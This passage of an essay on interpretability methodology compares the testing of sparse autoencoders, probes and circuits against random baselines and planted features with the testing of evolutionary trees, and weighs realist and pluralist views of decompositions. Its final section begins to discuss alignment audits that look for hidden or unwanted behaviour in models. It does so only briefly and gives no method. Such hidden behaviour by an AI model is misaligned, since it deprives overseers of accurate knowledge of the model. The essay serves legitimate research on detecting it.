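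| Remove the suspected pattern from the data, keep the task, and retrain | Agreement remains | Agreement disappears | Agreement remains |
| Disable the matching parts in each network and test new inputs | Both make the predicted errors | No predicted errors | No predicted errors |

The first experiment needs tools that differ in more than their settings, because two sparse dictionaries are both designed to keep few latents active. Researchers can also run the tool on untrained networks.

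Fu and colleagues came close to the second experiment when they trained networks only on sums, so that the numbers no longer came from ordinary text. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 still appeared in nine-digit addition, and they changed with the base. The task was responsible there, whereas in the LSTM the frequencies were probably enough. But a pattern in the data may also be why networks acquire a mechanism, in which case removing the pattern would remove the mechanism too. The second experiment can therefore show where a likeness came from, but not whether the networks use it.

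That requires the third experiment, and the predicted errors must be specific. A network that adds numbers by the pizza method should fail on particular pairs of numbers when only one of its circles is left, and Zhong and colleagues found such failures. A general loss of accuracy would be much weaker evidence, since disabling almost any important part can cause one. Researchers could go further and transplant the part from one network to another. They would fit a simple map between the two networks' activations on some inputs, then use it to swap activations on new inputs. The map has to be simple and the test inputs new because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can do the computation itself.

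## Testing decompositions against chance and against known answers

Parsimony returns a shortest evolutionary tree for any table of characters, even a random one. A sparse autoencoder likewise returns a dictionary for any set of activations, even those of an untrained network. To judge a result, researchers therefore need to know how well the same method would do if there were nothing to find.

Random data can produce evolutionary trees that look surprisingly good. In *Signal, Noise, and Reliability in Molecular Phylogenetic Analyses*, Hillis and Huelsenbeck (1992) generated 8,000 tables of random characters for between 5 and 25 imaginary species. Biologists commonly took a single best tree as a good sign. But with nine species and 50 random characters, parsimony, which favors the tree requiring the fewest changes, picked a single winner from 135,135 possible trees nearly half the time. With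 500 random characters it did so more than 70% of the time, because more characters spread the number of changes per tree over a wider range and make exact ties rarer. A clear margin was not much better as evidence. With nine species and 500 characters, the winner could need six fewer changes than the runner-up even when the data were random.

So a unique best answer, which many explanations of networks lack, would not be enough to show that the answer describes anything.

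### Shuffling the characters

Daniel Faith and Peter Cranston proposed a more direct test in 1991, in *Could a Cladogram This Short Have Arisen by Chance Alone?* The biologist finds the length of the shortest tree for the real table, then shuffles each character's states among the species at random, one character at a time. If four species had feathers, four still do, but probably a different four. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every state but removes any tendency for different characters to support the same groupings of species. The biologist finds the shortest tree for the shuffled table and repeats the process many times. The permutation tail probability is the share of tables whose shortest tree is at least as short as the real table's.

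The ten characters from the earlier parsimony example show how the test works. Six joined A with B, three joined A with C and one joined A with D. After shuffling, each character is equally likely to support any of the three trees. A shuffled table does as well as the real one if at least six of its ten characters support the same tree:

3 × P(at least 6 of 10, each with chance 1/3) = 13,563 / 59,049 ≈ 0.23

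Almost a quarter of shuffled tables would fit a tree as well as this one does, so these ten characters give little reason to think that a tree produced them. A hundred characters in the same proportions would pass the test easily, because fewer than one in a million shuffled tables would fit as well.

Passing shows only that the characters agree more than expected by chance. In Felsenstein's case, a typical sample of a thousand characters would pass the test with the false tree, and fewer than one shuffle in ten million would match it. The agreement is real, but two fast-changing lineages produced it. A table can also contain historical information about one group of species and none about another, as Hillis and Huelsenbeck point out. In *Cladistics* in 1992, Bult, Källersjö, Farris and colleagues warned that a test based on the shortest tree's length can imply strong structure in ambiguous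 data.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each finished model, on the same model before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. As a control, they fed the finished model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual embedding. A language model then wrote a description of each latent, and they measured how well the description predicted which tokens activated it.

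In the largest model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest model.

A random network can score well because it still treats the same token in much the same way each time. One latent from a randomised copy fired on the word "tasks", which is easy to describe. Some algebra shows why an autoencoder can find such latents. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns this into

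Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An autoencoder could therefore recover structure from a network that had learned nothing, because that structure was already in the text.

This makes an untrained network a less clear-cut test than a shuffled table. No tree is correct for shuffled characters, but Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a "tasks" latent may accurately describe the little that a random network does. In that case, the mistake would be to attribute it to training.

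They also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random versions most still responded to only one or a few. Some of the trained model's latents responded to varied tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can hide what training adds, not that sparse autoencoders miss it.

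Defenders of dictionaries can also cite earlier comparisons. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that description scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more about the state of a chess game from a trained network than from a random one. Chess is a good test because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, does not correspond to any one token.

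The result that most helps the realist comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. Latents from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could also get high description scores, but they did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with a new seed. About half of the latents from the trained GPT-2 did recur. The sparsity rule was the same for both networks, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. Something about the trained network makes many of its latents repeatable, although this does not show that the network uses them.

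### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, so training could change when each latent fired but not its direction. Another fixed the encoder at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder directions and the firing thresholds. In the third, the decoder directions started at random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

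They tested each dictionary in several ways. One test used the single best latent to detect a concept, such as a news topic, with 0.5 as the score for guessing. Another copied latent values from one city to another, so that the model would place Paris in Japan, for example, but would still complete a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". Its score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

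| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents from the dictionary that stayed near its random start were also almost as easy to describe as fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on the standard tests do not guarantee that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

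The claim in their summary that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries is too strong. It is based on whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did best on both detecting and editing. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well.

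The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still move a long way towards a feature at right angles to that point, up to a similarity of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a dictionary of random directions has almost no chance of containing an exact match for an arbitrary feature, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could already be useful.

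The editing test is also flawed, because an intervention that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. On Llama 3 8B, one failed baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained dictionary scored 0.527. We can learn little about either dictionary from this near-tie. This supports the main complaint of Korznikov and colleagues, who present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against dictionaries.

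### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which forms of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then report their uncertainty and run the same analysis on B randomised networks:

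p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on the token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

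The comparison depends on what the researcher randomises. The Pythia experiment kept the trained embeddings, so it measured only what the later layers added. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training had produced any geographical information at all.

Comparison with randomised networks also doesn't settle which explanation is right. The XOR network had thousands of perfect explanations, and this test would not distinguish between them. The paper gives a smaller example. A network copies its input X, either 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly, and no simplicity rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B fails to predict.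 Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves the explanation that includes both units.

When at least one available explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. The paper points out that realists need this kind of evidence because they claim that one explanation is the true one.

### A virus with a recorded history

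Biologists need a known evolutionary tree to test whether a method gives the right one. David Hillis and four colleagues made one in 1992 with T7, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew it with a chemical that causes mutations, split the population repeatedly and recorded each split. They then gave five tree-building methods data from the final lineages only. All five recovered the correct branching order, although their estimates of the branch lengths varied. Parsimony also reconstructed the ancestors' DNA maps with more than 98% accuracy. A Macmillan biology textbook says such studies have confirmed the accuracy of phylogenetic methods.

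But this history was easy to recover. The splits came at regular intervals, so the tree had no pair of unusually long branches. The experimenters also passed the virus through small populations, where mutations accumulated almost regardless of whether they helped the virus.

In 1997, a group that included Hillis reported a harder case, in which they had adapted lineages of another virus, φX174, to high temperatures and different hosts. Separate lineages acquired many of the same mutations, so building a tree from whole genomes gave the wrong history, and a statistical test rejected the true one. The T7 experiment, where the true history was also known, had shown that the methods worked under its conditions, but selection made the conditions different for φX174.

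### Planted features and compiled programs

The closest equivalent for dictionaries is synthetic data with planted features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close relative that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input, recovered only 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, although they and BatchTopK each explained about two-thirds of the variance. The data must have contained enough information to identify the features, since TopK found them.

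In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction alone would not have shown which type recovered more features. Matryoshka's poor result fits its design, since these planted features had no hierarchy for its nested dictionaries to use.

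Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose planted features tend to occur together. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and the nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

It is unclear whether TopK's advantage carries over to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues call the advantage an artifact of the synthetic setup because, on Gemma, TopK dictionaries with random parts scored close to fully trained ones. But they also argue that the tests they used on Gemma cannot distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones. If so, those tests cannot show that TopK's advantage has disappeared, and their conclusion does not follow.

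A failure on planted data is more informative than a success, because it shows that a method can miss features even when its assumptions about them hold. But such a failure does not prove that the method will fail on a real network, whose features may be easier to separate than 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

Circuits need a different kind of known answer. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know which part carries out each step. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, with most weights at zero and a separate direction for each variable. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, therefore uses networks that were trained to follow known circuits and so have more realistic weights. The training also stopped everything outside the circuit from affecting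 the output, which makes the answer clear but removes the kind of redundancy that GPT-2 has in its backup attention heads.

T7 was a real virus with real mutations, and the experimenters controlled only its history. The closest equivalent in neural networks may be the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to use one of two rules. The researchers knew the rules in advance, but not how the trained networks would implement them.

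### Agreement between independent data

Most species have no recorded history, so biologists also check whether separate data sets lead to the same tree. David Penny, Leslie Foulds and Michael Hendy did this in 1982 with five proteins from 11 species. There are 34,459,425 possible trees for 11 species, so unrelated data would rarely give similar ones. The trees from the five proteins were far more alike than expected by chance. Mutations in one protein do not cause mutations in another, and a common history explains why the trees agree.

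Agreement across independent data sets is better evidence than agreement between two methods on the same data. Velasco observes that systematists treat agreement between methods as extra support for a tree, but that the practice lacks a philosophical justification. Two methods can make the same mistake about one table. Independent data protect against accidents in a single table, but not against a bias that affects every table. For example, if two lineages evolve quickly in all five proteins, parsimony may wrongly group them together in all five trees.

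Biologists also need to decide how much disagreement between trees matters. *A randomisation test of the null hypothesis that two cladograms are sample estimates…* (1993) assumes that two trees are estimates of the same history, and tests whether they differ more than sampling error would explain. Its example compares the anatomy of a group of sponges with their molecular data. Interpreters of networks could compare dictionaries in the same way. Two dictionaries always differ somewhat, so a difference between methods matters only if it is larger than the difference between two seeds of one method.

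It is less obvious what would count as independent data about a single network, because activations depend on the weights that produced them, so the two are not independent in the way that two proteins are. But an autoencoder trained on one layer's activations never uses the weights of later layers. Those weights would therefore provide separate evidence if they read from the latents' directions more than from random directions with the same overall spread. Training history could also provide evidence, since if a group of weights forms one mechanism, copies of the network saved during training might show the group becoming useful at about the same time.

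Researchers have made parts of this comparison, but nobody seems to have run an equivalent of the five-protein study by decomposing one network separately from several kinds of data and testing whether the results agree more than chance would predict. Bushnaq and colleagues ran weight-based and activation-based methods on the same model, but mainly compared how faithful and repeatable the methods were. Cao and colleagues linked pieces of weights to activation latents by training them together, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

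Held-out interventions are the most practical source of known answers, because a researcher can fit a decomposition without them and then test its predictions against them. Chanin and colleagues did this on a small scale with the word "short". Their ablation result conflicted with the dictionary, revealing an error in it.

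## What a decomposition could be true of

Even if a decomposition passes every test on held-out interventions, it is correct in the realist's sense only if there is some fact for it to match. Biologists who classify organisms can point to the branching of lineages. For neural networks, the candidate facts are causal structure, training history, regularities that allow a shorter description, and how independently the network's parts work.

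### Why clades exist whatever the method

In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all of its descendants. Once a lineage has split, some later organisms descend from one branch and some from the other whether or not anyone classifies them, so a clade does not depend on a similarity coefficient.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual thing with a beginning and an end, and that organisms are its parts rather than examples of it. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed, but Hull held that an animal identical to an extinct pterodactyl would belong to a new species if it evolved today, because it would have a different origin. The same reasoning applies to clades.

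Branching also explains why clades form a hierarchy, in which any two clades are either nested or separate. If every lineage has only one parent lineage and two clades share a member, both founding ancestors lie on the single line of descent that leads to that member. One founder therefore descends from the other, and the later founder's whole clade lies inside the earlier one's.

*Bushes in the Tree of Life* quotes Richard Dawkins's blunt statement of this realism, that there is one true tree, "the unique pattern of evolutionary branchings that actually happened". A realist can still accept the article's warning that even vast amounts of conventional data may never resolve some parts of the tree.

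### Hierarchy without a theory of evolution

Pattern cladists such as Norman Platnick thought biologists could find this hierarchy without assuming anything about how it arose. Brady, in *Parsimony, Hierarchy, and Biological Implications* (1983), argues that parsimony has no biological content. It finds the nested arrangement that fits a table with the fewest violations, where a violation is a character that has to appear in more than one place, and it would work the same way on a table from linguistics. The biological claim is that organisms' characters form a hierarchy, and Brady thinks too many violations would refute it.

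A pattern cladist can be a realist about the pattern. Brady compares the pattern to the behaviour of billiard balls, in which people can notice a law before they have any theory of mechanics. *On the Independence of Systematics* opposes Mayr's view that the purpose of classification is to record evolutionary reconstructions. Brady's best evidence is Donn Rosen's work on two groups of Central American fish. Rosen built a tree for each group from anatomy, then found that the trees agreed with where the fish lived. He had not used geography to build the trees, so the agreement is a reason to think that parsimony did not simply create the pattern.

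But Brady also concedes that anyone who builds such a tree has already decided that the characters form a hierarchy. When characters conflict, the cladist looks for the best hierarchy and does not ask whether there is one. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder has similarly decided that activations are sparse sums of dictionary elements. They could follow the pattern cladists and treat the dictionary purely as a summary of activations. This would be consistent, but they would then have no reason to expect any particular result from an ablation.

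### Where the history is not a tree

Bacteria and other microbes without a cell nucleus pass genes to neighbours as well as to offspring, and the neighbours may be distant relatives. In *Pattern pluralism and the Tree of Life hypothesis*, Doolittle and Bapteste (2007) argue that there is therefore no single true tree of all life. They point out that Darwin took it as given that organisms fall into groups within groups, and offered branching descent as the explanation. Later biologists also cited the groups as proof of branching, which is circular. Similarities inherited from a common ancestor can't provide independent proof, because biologists need some assumption of hierarchy to tell them from similarities that evolved separately. Many of the computer programs biologists use can only produce trees, so they would return one whether or not the history was tree-like.

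In 1987 the microbiologist Carl Woese, who extended the tree to bacteria, proposed testing for rampant gene transfer by checking whether different genes from the same organisms gave conflicting trees. He thought this would probably not be a serious problem. Doolittle and Bapteste reply that gene trees often disagree, and that researchers can seldom prove that the trees agree.

Gene transfer also undermines the proof that clades are always nested or separate, because the proof assumed one parent lineage. Suppose a bacterium gets half its genes from lineage P and half from lineage Q. If both count as its ancestors, the descendants of P and the descendants of Q overlap, and neither group contains the other.

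*Trashing Life's Tree* (Franklin-Hall 2010) describes two responses. Some biologists refine the tree, for example by restricting it to core genes that lineages did not exchange, or by allowing branches to rejoin. Others, including Doolittle, reject it. Another possible refinement is a tree of cells, since every bacterium comes from the division of an earlier one. According to *The network of life*, Doolittle considers this a watered-down version of Darwin's theory that avoids the real task of reconstructing evolutionary paths. A tree of cells could be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to which genes a bacterium has.

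Doolittle and Bapteste propose "pattern pluralism", the view that different models are appropriate, and true, for different organisms, scales or purposes. *How stands the Tree of Life a century and a half* reports that many researchers think this gives up too much, because there is no well-organised alternative to the tree.

Doolittle and Bapteste accept that microbes have a history, and that a complete account of it would include every gene transfer. They deny that this history has the shape that tree-building methods assume. *Prokaryotic evolution and the tree of life are two different things* (Bapteste, O'Malley and colleagues, 2009) makes the same objection by arguing that a universal tree requires evolution to be tree-like across all of life. Similarly, a realist about networks must show more than that some fact about the network exists. A sparse dictionary could be correct only if that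 fact has the form of a sparse dictionary.

### Causal structure under intervention

Causal structure is an obvious candidate for what a decomposition could be true of, since researchers already test parts by changing them. The weights determine what the network would do after any change to its activations, even one that nobody makes, and that behavior does not depend on any simplicity criterion.

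However, these causal facts do not always determine how to divide the network into parts. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, and the next layer outputs a + b. We could also describe the first layer with s = a + b and d = a − b, in which case the output is just s. Raising a by 1 while holding b fixed raises both s and d by 1, so both descriptions predict that the output rises by 1. The two descriptions agree about every intervention. The second has fewer connections, but preferring it for that reason means applying a simplicity criterion.

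They also agree that the output does not change if a rises and b falls by the same amount. A realist can call that a fact about the network without relying on any criterion. If an activation function were applied separately to a and b, that would be a reason to prefer those two numbers, as it is for MLP neurons.

In practice, the same experimental result can also fit several accounts of what a part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their song, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts the song because it also disturbs regions downstream. Neural networks have the opposite problem, because later parts can partly compensate when an experimenter removes an attention head.

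Better interventions can often help decide between rival accounts. Mice waiting to make a movement show preparatory activity on both sides of one brain region. Each side might maintain the activity alone, the two might be redundant, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that each side can maintain the activity and help to restore it in the other. Experiments like this can rule out accounts that make different predictions, but they can't settle a choice like the one between a, b and s, d.

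### Training history

Training, like evolution, really happened, and developers can save a copy of the weights after every step, which is a far better record than fossils. But a training step can adjust all the weights together, whereas lineages change separately after they split. The record shows how each weight moved, but to group the weights by how they moved, a researcher would have to choose a measure of similarity, as Sokal and Sneath did.

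Studying training may reveal more than this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms networks have learned, and that how and why those mechanisms form is still open to study.

The more serious objection is that if training history made a decomposition correct, two networks with exactly the same weights could have different mechanisms because they reached those weights by different routes. Yet they would give the same output for every input and respond identically to every intervention. Origins matter to whether a new pterodactyl belongs to the old species, but a mechanism is supposed to produce a network's present behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

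A part's history may be a better way to settle what the part is for. Biologists often say that the heart is for pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, training may have kept a group of neurons because they helped close quotation marks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations by purpose "telic" and distinguish them from the step-by-step causal explanations they think the field should seek.

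### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 1991 essay, *Real Patterns*, that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list. Dennett's example was a picture of 900 black or white dots, arranged in regular stripes, with some of the dots flipped at random. If a share q of the dots are flipped, then apart from a short rule for the stripes, the best description takes about

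900 × (−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)) bits

Listing every dot in the 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. Describing it as stripes plus a list of flipped dots takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are flipped, 422 if 10% are, and 730 if 25% are. At 50% this description saves nothing, and there is no pattern. The stripes at 10% are real even though 90 of the dots don't fit them, because anyone who knows about the stripes can describe the picture in fewer bits.

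Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply Dennett's idea of real patterns to grammar in language models. They argue that a pattern can be real and explanatory even if it does not correspond neatly to any one mechanism. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they have never thought about it and probably have no separate part of the brain for that belief. The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman question this use of Dennett because in another of his examples, the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, while language seems to have a tidy theory on top of a messy system. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs, which Dennett also counted as real patterns, have messy causes too.

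This helps realists about grammar more than realists about mechanisms. If a pattern need not correspond to any one mechanism, finding it does not show which parts of the network produce it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat patterns more cautiously, as candidates that researchers then have to locate in the system and test by experiment.

Dennett also accepted that two people could see different patterns in the same picture. One might use a simple rule with many exceptions, and the other a complicated rule with few. If both rules shorten the description by a similar amount, there need not be any further fact about which one is the real pattern.

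AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against the hope of finding short descriptions. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and the essay describes as unlikely the prospect of anyone reducing the model's behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Compression also discards rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

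The point about rare cases is a good reason to report what a description leaves out. The point about size is weaker, because a researcher can explain how a model closes quotation marks without explaining everything else it does. Similarly, the stripes in Dennett's example exist even if no short rule accounts for every dot.

### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. For most purposes, someone studying the whole building can therefore describe each room by its average temperature.

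A small example shows how this could make one division better than another. Suppose a system has four units. Units 1 and 2 interact with strength 1, as do units 3 and 4, and every other pair interacts with strength 0.01, for a total of 2.04. Dividing the units into {1, 2} and {3, 4} cuts interactions worth 0.04, or 2% of the total, while dividing them into {1, 3} and {2, 4} cuts 99%. The first division would be better no matter who examined the system. But if every pair interacted equally, every division into two pairs would cut two-thirds of the total, and none would be better than the others.

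On this account, realism can be true of one network and false of another, but a network may not be modular enough for realism to be true of it. AI Frontiers describes AI models as complex systems with countless weak connections, and adds that they often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers. Redundancy between separate modules could also explain this. The neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama accounted for a layer's contribution in only about a tenth of cases. That may mean most of the computation isn't modular, or only that neurons are the wrong units to group.

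Simon argued for expecting modules by comparing two watchmakers who build watches from 1,000 pieces and have a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a piece. An unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. A watchmaker who has to add all 1,000 pieces without a break succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one who builds stable units of ten pieces finishes each unit about 90% of the time. Evolution may favour modules for a similar reason. But training adjusts a complete network that stays intact between steps, so Simon's argument gives little reason to expect modules in neural networks.

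Measured interaction strengths also depend on the researcher's choice of inputs and, in the residual stream, of coordinates. The evidence for realism would be strong if one division remained much better than its rivals across many reasonable choices, and very weak if it were only slightly better under one choice.

### One explanation or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the view that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They call the ideal explanation of a model's behaviour, in terms of its own learned structure, the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at every layer match the model's actual ones. This standard is stricter than matching the final output, and an explanation can fail to meet it.

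Their argument is a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They apply it first to a network that predicts new cases well, arguing that its success would be a miracle if its representations did not correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to an explanation that predicts the network's activations layer by layer, since that would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

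Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument does not establish that. Success may be a reason to think an explanation is roughly true, but two explanations can be equally successful. Both dictionaries in the dog example, one with a complete "animal" latent and one without, reproduce every activation perfectly, so they are equally faithful by this definition even though they decompose the activations into different parts. A complete record of the calculation is also perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a record is always available, but reject it as an explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Choosing one explanation therefore requires some criterion besides faithfulness.

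Elsewhere in the paper they say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob, who says there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The two parts of their view fit together if the network has a real organisation that people can describe in several ways, but less well if only one description is correct.

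Williams and colleagues start from the idea that a network can have several correct decompositions. On their view, researchers treat feature splitting as a problem only because they assume that one size of dictionary must be right. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, a decomposition can still be wrong, since a bad one will make false predictions.

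According to the forum argument behind the egg and cube example, a researcher can likewise count two, four or twenty features, as long as it is clear whether "feature" means a variable in the network's own computation, a class of input or a single example. The researcher can then call "blue egg" a feature without implying that the network computes with it.

Dupré has long defended a stronger pluralism, which he calls promiscuous realism. On this view, the same things can be legitimately classified in many ways that cut across one another, and each can reflect real similarities and differences. An ecologist may group whales with sharks as large ocean predators, while a systematist groups them with cows. Both groupings are correct, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. On the same view, one researcher could group a network's neurons by the inputs that activate them and another by their effects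 on the output, and both groupings could be correct.

It is hard to tell how common these views are among researchers. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified the philosophical assumptions of five papers on representation and interpretability. Three treated structure as a human construct, and none took a structural realist position. But one person did all the classifying and chose the papers partly because they were easy to follow, so the result is weak evidence about the field.

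### When the weights are open to inspection

A biologist who finds two equally good evolutionary trees can attribute the ambiguity to lost evidence. A researcher who finds two equally good decompositions of a neural network can't, because no evidence has been lost, and there may be no further fact that would decide between them.

Realists can reply that someone could know every weight in a network without knowing how its parts are organised. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Although the weights had always determined this behaviour, researchers could explain it only after they found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of things and to the written words for them.

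Work on modular addition shows that such ignorance can last for years. Researchers found that one layer of a small network in effect multiplied two quantities, and confirmed it by trying every input, but did not know how the layer did it. One of them later suggested that it used the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with straight segments in place of the curves. Later work found that the layer was approximating an integral of trigonometric functions. The researchers had every weight throughout, and more analysis still changed the answer.

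These cases show that people can miss a fact even when they have the information needed to find it, but not that there is a fact behind every ambiguity. For example, someone who knows every digit of 8,633 may not know that its only prime factorisation is 89 × 97. But 8,633 can also be written as 8,000 + 633 or as 4,000 + 4,633, and no amount of study would show that one of these sums is the real one. Splitting a weight matrix into pieces is like writing a number as a sum, unless a further condition narrows the choice. Peng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sparse dictionary is more like a prime factorisation. Whether a real language model meets those conditions is an empirical question.

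Biologists make a similar distinction when they draw three lineages branching from a single point on an evolutionary tree. Sometimes they do not know which two lineages split last. In other cases, all three may have separated at the same time, so no two are more closely related to each other than to the third. More data can resolve the branching order only in the first case.

The XOR network, where two different algorithms passed every interchange intervention, is the hardest case for the realist. Further analysis of the same tests cannot separate the two algorithms. A realist could propose new tests that push activations to values they never take in normal use. Such tests might favour one algorithm, but it is doubtful that the network's behaviour in those states determines how it computes XOR in normal use.

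### Which views need a unique answer

Only some of these positions are in trouble if several decompositions survive every test:

| Position | What makes a decomposition correct | Does it need a unique answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | It matches the explanation inside the network | Yes, since they claim that explanation is unique |
| Near-decomposability | Its parts interact weakly with one another | Only where one division is clearly better than the rest |
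| Real patterns | It captures a regularity that shortens the description | No |
| Williams and colleagues | It supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention | No |
| Dupré's realism | It reflects real similarities and differences | No |
| Conventionalism | It is adequate and suits the user's criteria and purposes | No |

Positions that don't require a unique decomposition still require most decompositions to fail when tested against the network. If every decomposition passed, we would learn nothing about the network from one that did. The evidence that networks meet this weaker requirement is fairly good. The "short" ablation counted against a dictionary, and the lookup table failed once its supposedly unimportant pieces were allowed to be on. Similarities between separately trained networks are further evidence, where researchers can show that neither the data nor the tool produced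 them.

A conventionalist and a follower of Dupré's realism can agree that which of several correct decompositions a researcher should use depends on the researcher's purpose, and that each one describes something real. They disagree when two adequate decompositions contradict each other at the same level, as the two XOR algorithms do about which intermediate values the network computes. A conventionalist can pick whichever is more convenient, but a realist who accepts many classifications still can't accept two that contradict each other, and must find a test that separates them or claim only what they have in common.

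## What an audit can claim from a decomposition

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unwanted behaviour. Auditors need to know whether a statement in their report would still hold if they had used a different tool, and that depends on what they are claiming. They seldom need to know whether one decomposition is uniquely correct.

| Claim | What it needs | Does it depend on the decomposition? |
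|---|---|---|
| This part affects that behaviour | An intervention on the part, with a control of similar size | No |
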